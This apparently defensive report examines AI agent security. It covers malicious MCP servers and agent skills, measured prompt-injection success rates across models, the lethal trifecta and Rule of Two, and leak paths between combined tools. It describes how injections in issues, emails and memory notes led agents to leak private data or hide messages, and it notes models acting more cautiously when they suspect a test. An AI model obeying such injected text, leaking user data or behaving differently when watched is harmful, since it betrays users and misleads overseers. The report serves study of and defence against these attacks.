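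Pinning a tool completely is hard because most programs depend on dozens of other packages. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an MCP server that an administrator had pinned to an exact release. James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found that it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. The launcher kept the server's own version fixed but fetched its dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the installation. Of 69 packages, 23 changed, including the one that handled cryptography. These changes weren't an attack, but an attacker who hijacked any of those packages could have run code with the server's access, which in Corelight's lab extended to the firewall.

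Lagermann then froze five servers by pinning every dependency to its hash. They started 457 times over the next two weeks without any change. But frozen software also misses security fixes. In one frozen server, 40 packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day.

The agent's own check can also fail. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* described a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini that let an attacker replace a trusted plugin with a malicious one even when the plugin was pinned by hash. AIR, which sells security scanning for agent add-ons, says that no marketplace could fix the flaw and that users had to update the agents themselves.

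Users can't freeze the code of a remote server because they have no copy of it. A host can still detect changes to the tool descriptions, but the operator can replace the program behind them at any time. The code in the public repository may not be the code that runs, as OX's Moshe Siman Tov Bustan points out in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). OX looked up 15,465 listings of MCP servers, covering 5,095 distinct hostnames. About 2.3% no longer led anywhere, and six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Whoever bought one of those domains would start receiving requests from any agent still set up to use the old server.

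### Agent skills

A skill is a package of written instructions for a type of task, often with scripts that the agent can run. *APEX* (2026), a paper on defending agents, describes skills as combining instructions, executable helpers and saved state into reusable workflows. While an MCP tool's description mainly explains how to call a function, a skill's main purpose is to instruct the agent. Telling a hostile skill from a useful one therefore means judging what its text would lead an agent to do.

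Skills are also harder to monitor than MCP tools. With an MCP tool, a company can record what the agent sent and what came back. With a skill, it can see that the agent loaded the instructions and that a file later disappeared, but it mostly has to guess whether the two are connected, according to research by the security company Noma in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026).

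The first large wave of malicious skills appeared on ClawHub, the marketplace for the agent OpenClaw. Koi audited 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). One campaign accounted for 335 of them. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill.

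The campaign's skills had professional-looking documentation and offered things like cryptocurrency tracking or YouTube summaries. Some used misspellings of ClawHub's name. Every skill listed a "prerequisite" for the user to install. On Windows, this was an archive containing a program that recorded keystrokes. On a Mac, it was a script to paste into the terminal, which installed Atomic Stealer, a commercially available program for stealing passwords and other data. These instructions targeted the user rather than the agent, so the largest known attack on ClawHub was mostly conventional social engineering. Koi also found a few skills that hid a back door in working code or sent out the agent's own credentials.

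A separate audit of about 4,000 skills by Snyk, which sells tools for finding security flaws, found at least one critical problem in 534 of them (13.4%) and some flaw in 1,467 (36.8%). The first figure is close to Koi's but measures something different, because Snyk counted exposed passwords along with malware. Some of those 534 skills therefore probably came from careless authors rather than hostile ones.

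Noma argues that skills are less exposed to rug pulls than MCP servers, because a skill is usually a static file that the user has to update by hand. That protection seems limited in practice. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported on attackers who had cloned skills and added code for stealing credentials later. Researchers at Zenity Labs traced 1.7 million downloads to one family of these skills.

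A skill can also expose an agent to attack by accident. Aikido found instructions in 237 code repositories, nearly all copied from one original, that told agents to run a package called react-codeshift. The package did not exist, and a language model had apparently made up the name. An Aikido researcher registered the name and then saw one to four downloads a day, which the company attributes to agents following the instructions. An attacker who had registered it first could have run code on those machines without changing any of the skills.

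### Which kinds of attack are common?

Between July and October 2026, OX analysed 542,207 open-source npm packages, Python packages, MCP servers and agent skills to compare these attacks across different types of software. In its report, OX urges companies to make the sort of checks that its own security products perform, so it has a financial interest in the results.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers OX flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code during installation or loading. For flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%. A scanner that looks only for malicious code at installation would miss much of what OX found. These percentages cover only flagged components, so without the number of flagged servers they can't show how likely a given server is to be malicious.

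OX also found a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, and reported that 67% of servers ran on infrastructure their publisher controlled, where outsiders can't verify the code. It's unclear from the magazine's account whether the 70% and 67% cover all the servers OX examined or only the flagged ones. The magazine also reports that 82% "were malicious in their first observed version", which can only sensibly refer to servers OX had judged malicious, since otherwise four out of five MCP servers would be attacks.

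Koi exposed postmark-mcp by noticing a change from a clean version to a malicious one. If the 82% figure is right, that method would miss most malicious servers, because they had no clean version on record. The figure doesn't show that rug pulls are rare, because the first version OX observed may not have been the first one published, and the count may miss a remote server that changes its code but keeps its description.

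## How often do attacks succeed against current models?

Published success rates for prompt injection against current models range from zero to more than 90%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, and much of the rest comes from how testers set up the attack and what they counted. Testers can easily make the same model look nearly immune or quite exposed without reporting anything false.

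### What the rate counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Testers usually calculate it in one of two ways. They can divide the successful attempts by all attempts:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{attempts}} = \frac{\text{successful attempts}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

Or they can give the attacker up to $k$ attempts at each scenario, meaning a task for the agent, a place for the hostile text and a harmful goal, and count the scenarios that the attacker breaks at least once:

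$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{scenarios}}(k) = \frac{\text{scenarios with a success within } k \text{ attempts}}{\text{all scenarios}}$$

The success rate per attempt can be much lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model the company released in July, reports both for a coding test in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 scenarios, about a third of the total. The share of scenarios is more relevant to a company worried about a persistent attacker, while the rate per attempt is more useful for estimating what happens when someone sends one hostile email to a great many people.

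The early standard test was AgentDojo, released by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2024, which plants injections in the results of an agent's tool calls. It doesn't cover coding agents or agents that operate a screen, doesn't check whether the user would notice the attack, and isn't updated on a schedule. Any fixed set of attacks becomes less informative with age, because developers can prepare for it while real attackers develop new methods. Anthropic reports that its models now score at or near the maximum on most public benchmarks. A perfect score on an old test is therefore weak evidence of security, especially since adaptive attacks have broken defences that had reported an attack success rate of 0%.

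### The Gray Swan competition

Researchers can get new attacks by paying people to invent them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a three-week competition run by the AI security company Gray Swan, with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. Several companies whose models were tested, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, helped design the scenarios. Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, which at least kept them from targeting a particular company.

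Of the scenarios, 18 covered agents with specialised tools, 15 covered coding agents and 8 covered agents that use a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

To count as a success, the attack also had to stay hidden. In most scenarios, a program first checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, then a second judge scored whether the agent's final reply concealed both the action and the injection. This requirement greatly lowered the reported success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply passed the second judge in only about 53% of those cases, so its reported rate was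 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest reported rate, 0.5%. Since 23.7% of its harmful actions passed both judges, its rate would have been roughly 2% if Gray Swan had counted the action alone.

The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and submit the attack for judging only if the response looked promising. Dziemian and colleagues count every try, which gives an overall success rate of 3.2% (8,648 of 271,588). Counting only the 67,634 attacks submitted for judging would give 12.8%.

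Participants broke even the model with the lowest rate, Claude Opus 4.5, in 13 of 37 scenarios over about 12,000 attempts. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These counts and the rates exclude four scenarios from an opening round, which Gray Swan left out of its final reporting. Successes against each model accumulated fairly steadily throughout, so there was little sign that participants were running out of ideas.

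Attacks also carried over between models, mostly from harder targets to easier ones. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker with the resources to practise on the hardest target can therefore build a collection of attacks that works on most other models. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

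The most successful general strategy was fake reasoning written to look like the agent's own, which succeeded in 4.3% of attempts. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models treat text according to how it sounds. But most of the models in the competition had their reasoning mode turned off, so the strategy may work differently when it is on.

### Is the competition rate an upper bound?

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. Participants could read the whole conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually knows neither, and would first have to find out which tools the assistant has or what a particular message is called. "Single-turn" means that the agent did one turn of work after reading the attack, possibly with several tool calls, and the attacker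 couldn't respond to what it did. The bound therefore doesn't apply to longer attacks that adapt along the way.

Calling the average success rate an "upper bound" seems right given what the attackers knew, but less so given their skill. The average includes beginners' attempts and experts' rough drafts, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A skilled attacker with the same information would probably succeed more often than that, as would an attacker who doesn't care whether the user finds out afterwards, for example because a payment can't be reversed. The researchers warn against reading the absolute rates as a measure of security in real deployments.

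### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Anthropic's figures from a newer Gray Swan benchmark can be used to check this. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which were selected because they worked across several models. A single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in fifteen would succeed $1 - 0.998^{15} = 3.0\%$ of the time, but the measured rate was 2.0%.

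The same thing happens with other models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* (November 2025) reported the Opus 4.5 figures below, which come from an older Gray Swan benchmark. The table's figures can therefore be compared within each row, but not across all the models.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
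| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older benchmark) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older benchmark) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

Rounding explains a little of the gap for Opus 5, since a true rate of 0.15% would also round to 0.2% and would give 2.2% over 15 attempts. The main reason is probably that some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding in 4% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.2%, but the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is only 2.1%. This is because nearly all the extra attempts go into scenarios where attacks never succeed, and a failed attempt is evidence that the attacker has picked one of those.

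So persistence helps an attacker a lot, but less than the simple formula implies. Even repeating the same attack can help, because models' responses vary from run to run. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the Claude or GPT model each had originally broken, at least half succeeded again, but many did not.

An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. If agents read 10,000 copies of a hostile email and each copy has a 0.2% chance of working, the attacker can expect about 20 successes. This assumes that the email is as effective as the benchmark's attacks and suits each agent's tools, which is hard to achieve in a mass mailing. Still, a success rate that looks negligible for one user may matter to a provider with millions of users.

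### The setting and the attacker

The same model can be robust in one kind of work and weak in another. Anthropic found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, never succeeded in a coding test. In a graphical interface, where the model works from screenshots, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

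More recent models show that there is no fixed order of difficulty. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded in Anthropic's July tests, with the models' reasoning mode on and no added safeguards:

| Model | Coding | Graphical interface | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
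| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

Opus 5 is eight to thirteen times harder to attack than Opus 4.8 across all three settings. This is the clearest evidence that attack success rates are falling, since the tests were the same for both models. Mythos 5 was about as resistant as Opus 5 outside the browser but almost as vulnerable as Opus 4.8 inside it, which its coding score alone would not have suggested.

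More capable models are not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared the models' attack success rates with their scores on a test of difficult science questions. The more capable models were slightly more robust, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant. The researchers think a model's family and training matter more. Turning on the reasoning mode has mixed effects. It cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

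The attackers also differ between the three columns. For coding and the graphical interface, Anthropic used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its attacks through trial and error. For the browser, it used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts at each scenario instead of 200. In the coding test, Shade had refined its attacks on earlier models before Anthropic ran it on the new ones. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might have a success rate above 0.56%.

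However, these tests make attacks easier than they are in real life. Shade could practise on the test scenarios and try each one 200 times. Anthropic points out that real attackers don't usually know the details of the system they are attacking, and that someone is more likely to notice them if they keep trying.

Success rates also depend on who delivers the hostile text. OpenAI updated the results of its automated attacker, GPT-Red, for the GPT-5.6 models in August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. For indirect injections, the average failure rate in OpenAI's tests was 3.77%, about 75 times as high. The indirect rate is the more relevant one for someone whose agent reads their mail.

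OpenAI's figures also show why rankings from different tests shouldn't be combined. Of the three GPT-5.6 variants, Luna had the lowest average attack success rate in OpenAI's indirect tests (2.94%, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol) but the highest rate within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic reported in July (43.9%, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol). The models may have changed between the two sets of tests, but differences in attacks and scoring alone could also reverse the ranking.

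### What a score of zero means

The strongest result in Anthropic's card comes from the browser test, where no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 environments that the company had kept out of the model's training. The model ran with auto mode on, which checks both the text coming in from tools and the agent's outgoing actions. The Decoder summarized Anthropic's position as saying that Opus 5 is nearly immune to prompt injection in the company's own software.

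Without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 8.5%, and with safeguards they succeeded in none. The 3.7% reported for Opus 5 without safeguards is a share of attempts, so it isn't comparable with that zero, which counts scenarios. For Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced the number of scenarios in which attackers succeeded from 81 to one. The older model with auto mode therefore did nearly as well as the new one, which suggests that most of the protection came from the safeguards.

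No failures in 129 scenarios also doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. If each scenario had an independent chance $p$ of failing, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^{129}$. That stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 2.3%, so the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an attacker breaking one scenario in 44. Each scenario allowed ten attempts, but counting them as 1,290 independent trials would overstate the evidence, because attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

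Even the 2.3% is a reliable estimate only if the scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent will meet. Anthropic selected scenarios in which the agent always saw the attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing, where an agent might never open the hostile page. But the test cannot include attacks that have not been invented yet.

The comparison also leaves out a common configuration, Claude Cowork without auto mode. Anthropic ran the test in Cowork, which always checks incoming text for injections, whether or not auto mode is on. For the "without safeguards" column, Anthropic removed that check to measure the model alone. A Cowork user without auto mode therefore probably faces a rate between the two columns, but Anthropic gives no browser figure for that case.

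### The figures in December 2026

At the start of December, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models on 17 safety benchmarks, including prompt injection. Until then, most public data on model safety had come from developers testing their own products. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result for prompt injection, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon was at 2.5%, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from Nvidia, had the worst result, at 94.3%.

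The difference of 0.2 percentage points between the two Gemini models is too small to matter much. The range from 2.3% to 94.3% matters more, since it comes from a single test. Open-weight models generally did worse. Anyone can download and run one without the checks a provider might add to its own service. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, said that a company hosting a model itself needs the model to behave reasonably by default. Kolter also warned that attackers are getting more sophisticated, using long, code-like passages that models treat as real instructions.

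The 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and the 2.0% for Opus 5 in July can be compared fairly only if both models faced the same attacks and scenarios with the same safeguards. Both figures are for up to 15 attempts and come from Gray Swan's work, but the results are five months apart.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a leaderboard from November 2026, gives less reassuring figures. PromptArmor is a security vendor, so it benefits if companies worry about their agents, and it advertises the test as having the highest attack success rates on the leading models. Its method is reasonable, however. The company took long professional tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark of office work, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. In one task, an agent has to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing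 ransomware.

Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the first 21 models that PromptArmor tested. The leaderboard uses $k = 5$, the usual notation for five attempts, and gives 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Success rate on FrontierBreach |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
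| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

The intervals for the first two models overlap heavily, as do those for GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models, so the exact order near the top is unreliable. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is well outside the margin of error, and the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card shows a gap in the same direction.

Opus 5 had a rate of 10.0% within 5 attempts here, compared with 2.0% within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. Long tasks may give an injection more chances to take effect, PromptArmor may have better attacks, and it may have kept the cases most likely to produce a breach. Each of these would raise the rate, but the published percentages can't separate their effects. Buyers should probably not treat 2% as the maximum rate for Opus 5 or 10% as a forecast for an ordinary office.

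In all of these tests, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and be more careful than usual. In the system card for its newest models, which the AI writer Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of knowing when it is under evaluation than GPT-6 Astra did. Anthropic found that Opus 5 voiced such suspicions less often than its recent predecessors, but an analysis of its internal activity also found cases where it suspected a test without saying so. Neither finding is specific to prompt injection, so it isn't clear how far this affects the rates above, if at all. If it does, it probably makes models look safer in tests than they are in use.

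## How does the risk grow as an agent gains tools?

Connecting another tool to an agent can raise the risk in three ways. A tool that returns text from outsiders gives attackers another place to plant instructions. A tool that can read private files, send messages or spend money lets a hijacked agent do more harm. Each new tool also creates combinations that someone may need to check, because the agent can pass one tool's output to any other. A mailbox adds a lot of risk in all three ways, while a calculator adds very little.

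An agent's tools largely determine what an attacker can gain from a successful prompt injection. The model's resistance to injection also matters, and it varies with the setting.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explained that an attacker can steal data through an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate externally. If any of these is missing, the theft fails because the attacker can't give the agent instructions, has no private data to steal, or can't receive the data.

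The ability to communicate externally is the easiest of the three capabilities to overlook. Willison counts making a web request, loading an image or giving the user a link to click as external communication, and EchoLeak used the last two. A single tool can also provide all three capabilities, as a mailbox does when it holds private data, accepts messages from strangers and can send messages out.

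Vendors had promptly fixed almost all the attacks of this type that Willison had collected, usually by closing the route through which the data left. That can work when one company designs the whole product. But MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources, and no vendor is responsible for the result, so Willison advises those users to avoid combining the three conditions at all. That is hard with some products, such as OpenClaw, whose architecture includes all three according to *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed scheme for classifying agents.

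### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the trifecta in GitHub's official MCP server. The user in the demonstration had a public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can report a problem with a public repository by opening a public issue, so the researchers opened an issue containing an injection.

The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent read the hostile issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. Anyone could read about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

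GitHub's server had worked as intended. Invariant Labs concluded that the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching it. Reviewing the server would not have revealed the attack, just as reviewing a mail server's code would not reveal that an email it delivers is hostile.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Invariant Labs proposed limiting the agent to one repository per session. The agent would keep all its GitHub tools but could no longer carry data from a private repository to a public one. A developer whose task involves two repositories would have to relax the rule. The demonstration gives no success rate and used a model that is now more than a year old, so it is better evidence of how the roles connect than of how often such attacks succeed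 against current agents.

### The Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta turned the same idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits an agent to two of three properties in any one session: [A] processing untrustworthy inputs, [B] access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] the ability to change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with a fresh context window, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent. The name comes from a 2019 rule for the Chromium browser project. As Willison explained in *Chromium Docs* (2025), Chromium's developers try to combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

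Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant that a spam message tries to hijack. The developer could remove [A] by letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, or remove [B] by running it in a test environment with no real data. To restrict [C], the developer could let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. It might research something on the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal system. Any hostile text it has picked up is still in the context window, but the agent can no longer send data out.

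The main addition to the trifecta is the phrase "change state", which includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the addition because the trifecta covers only data theft, and injections can do worse things.

But Willison later objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of [A] and [C] as safe, although an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. How serious this is depends on how broadly a developer reads [B]. If a payment account counts as a sensitive system, an agent that can spend money has all three properties and the rule already applies. If [B] means only confidential data, the rule would allow a web page to direct the agent's payments. Willison thought that adding an exception for [A] and [C] would spoil the rule's simplicity.

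An agent with only [A] and [B] can also cause harm. The phishing attack on Bunq's assistant needed only those two, and Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answers.

Memory creates a different problem because Meta counts properties per session. An agent with [A] and [B] could save a hostile note in one session, then follow it in a later session with [B] and [C]. Each session satisfies the rule unless the developer treats saving a note as a change of state, or the saved note as untrusted input. According to *ASTELD*, OpenClaw's memory files are vulnerable to this kind of attack.

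Meta also concedes that the rule doesn't fit some of the most sought-after uses well, such as background work where stopping for approval would be disruptive. For an assistant that must read and answer mail, the rule mostly shifts the burden to whoever approves the messages.

### Counting the leak paths

The trifecta can be turned into a count. Let $U$ be the number of tools that bring in untrusted content, $P$ the number that read private data, and $E$ the number that can send data out. A leak path takes one tool from each group, and the same tool may appear more than once, so

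$$\text{leak paths} = U \times P \times E.$$

Suppose an agent starts with a web reader and a document store. The web reader counts towards both $U$ and $E$, because a page request can carry data in the URL. The agent's owner then adds email, a code-hosting tool and a payment tool. The payment tool counts towards $E$ because a transfer can carry text in its description.

| Tools connected | U | P | E | Leak paths |
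|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web reader and document store | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Email added (all three roles) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Code hosting added (all three roles) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Payments added (sends data out) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 36 |

A leak of this type needs three roles. If every tool fills all three, $n$ tools give $n^3$ paths, so doubling the number of tools multiplies the paths by eight. This is slower than exponential growth, although *Trivial Trojans* (2025), a paper on malicious MCP servers, states that each new server "exponentially expands the attack surface". The number of possible sets of tools does double with each new tool, but a reviewer doesn't have to examine every set because a leak needs only three roles.

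An agent with 36 paths isn't 36 times as likely to leak as an agent with one. All the paths run through the same model, and 12 of them begin with the web reader, so a model that resists hostile web pages makes all 12 less likely to work. An attacker also needs only one path. Disconnecting email would cut the total from 36 to 12, and disconnecting code hosting as well would cut it to 2, but an attacker could still use a web page to steal a document. Disconnecting the document store too would remove only the last two paths, but it would improve security more than removing the other 34 because the agent would have no tool left that reads private data.

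Some paths also work better than others. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports tests of similar hostile text placed at different points in a task. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 12 of 20 trials when the first tool call delivered the text, 4 of 20 at the second call, 2 of 20 at the third, and none at the fourth or fifth. The paper treats only the first three calls as part of the agent's normal sequence, so the zeros may partly be due to the agent finishing before it reached the text. Twenty trials per position is also a small sample.

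The payment tool adds nine leak paths, but that count leaves out its main danger, which is that the agent will send money to the attacker. This attack requires no private data, and any of the three tools that bring in untrusted content could start it.

Private data doesn't always come from a tool. Dong and colleagues put a made-up user profile directly into the model's input, along with a policy that in most cases restricted its use. An untrusted memo then claimed that the task required details such as age and income. Each of five DeepSeek and Claude configurations was tested in 24 sessions, and they copied protected details into an otherwise valid tool call in 20.8% to 75.0% of sessions. The strictest privacy policy cut the overall rate from 66.7% to 26.7%. The researchers recorded the calls without sending them, so these rates measure attempted disclosures. A count of zero is reassuring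 only if there is also no private data in the agent's standing instructions, its memory or the user's messages.

### Dangerous combinations among real tools

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) looked for the three roles in 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers. A language model flagged 5,666 tools as possibly risky from their descriptions. The researchers then tried those tools in a working application and confirmed that 1,062 could fill at least one role. Of these, 487 could bring in outside content, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Most servers with a risky tool filled only one role, and two servers filled all three.

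So a reviewer who took one server at a time would rarely see a complete leak path. A user who installs several servers is in a different position. If someone picked $n$ servers at random from this collection, the chance of ending up with all three roles would be

$$\sum_{S \subseteq \{U,P,E\}} (-1)^{|S|}\, q_S^{\,n},$$

where $q_S$ is the share of servers that fill none of the roles in the set $S$. Zhao and colleagues' counts give about 5% for five servers, 21% for ten and 60% for twenty.

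Real users don't choose at random, and the true figures are probably higher. About 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers couldn't easily get, and others failed to run. The classification also looks strict, since only 3 of the 54 email and communication servers counted as bringing in outside content, although any tool that reads incoming mail does so.

Zhao and colleagues also built ten chains from popular tools and attacked each one ten times through Cursor, with approval prompts switched off. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most vulnerable chain, which led from a web fetcher through a file reader to Gmail, leaked in eight of its ten attempts. In the chain that never leaked, the agent would have had to read a web page, look up a work project and publish the details as the name of a folder in a music collection. The researchers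 think an agent is easier to lead from one tool to the next when the tools belong together.

In further tests of the same type of chain with other models and applications, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in 53 of 75 attempts, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet leaked in none. The leak path was the same for all of them, so these results are good evidence against reading the count as a success rate. However, the tests used only three fixed styles of attack, so they provide little evidence of what a persistent attacker could do to the two models that did not leak.

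Agent skills can combine in the same way. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub and found 651 that passed a check for ten dangerous combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. The same check flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills.

Most of those flags were false alarms. A person reviewed a sample of 200 with help from two language models, and about 18% were real risks after weighting for how common each combination was. From this the researchers estimate that roughly 4% of all pairs, or 8,600, are dangerous, though the estimate depends on an added assumption about how flags overlap. If the estimate is right, thousands of dangerous pairs would get past a scanner that examines one skill at a time.

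Combining tools can spread secrets even without an attacker. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents eight trustworthy MCP servers and ordinary office and programming tasks, then tracked fake credentials planted in the files and databases. On tasks that didn't require credentials, such as writing a summary or a report, the agents still moved them across a boundary in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4, the rate ranged from zero on some routes to 74.4% on another, and the transfers were concentrated in data that came through a web browser. The type of route explained more of the variation than the choice of model did. Most of these transfers would not have given anything to an outsider, since a boundary could be the line between two folders, but a credential copied into a shared report is easier to steal later.

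### Experiments that change the tools and keep the model

There is little direct evidence on how attack success changes as tools are added. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) varied the number of MCP servers while an attacker controlled one of them. The attack success rate was 47.8% with one server, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five.

An increase is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The paper pools results from three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. It describes the experiment as covering two to five servers, but also gives a figure for one server. That figure is identical to the rate it reports elsewhere for indirect injection in general, so the baseline may come from a different set of attacks. Because the attacker ran a server, the results also don't show what happens when all the tools are legitimate.

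Maloyan and Namiot also report results from restricting data flow between servers. Attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time with no restriction, 31.7% when the user had to approve each transfer, and 8.7% when the system blocked all transfers. Task completion fell from 94.2% to 87.4% and then 61.8%. If these figures are accurate, much of both the danger and the usefulness comes from the connections between tools.

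A cleaner experiment would add honest tools one at a time to a current model and leave the attacks unchanged. The closest results come from removing tools. *AgentDojo* (2024) includes a defence called a tool filter, in which the model chooses the tools it needs for a task before it reads any untrusted content. An agent asked to summarise mail would keep the tool for reading mail but not the one for sending it. The filter lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%.

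*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates the result for GPT-4o on 76 of the benchmark's tasks. Attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time with the filter and 40.2% with a defence that only put markers around tool output. When there was no attack, the filtered agent completed 69.7% of tasks and the unprotected agent 67.1%, so removing tools did not measurably reduce task completion.

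*AgentSentry* (2026) tested the same filter on three models. Without protection, their average attack success rates ranged from 26% to 39%. With the filter, the rates were 5.6%, 7.0% and 0%, but the 0% is misleading because that model completed only 6% of its tasks even when it was not under attack.

These experiments change both how many tools an agent has and which ones, and the risk probably depends on which ones. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) points out that an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have, however the attacker words the request. But removing twenty tools that the attacker doesn't need might make no difference.

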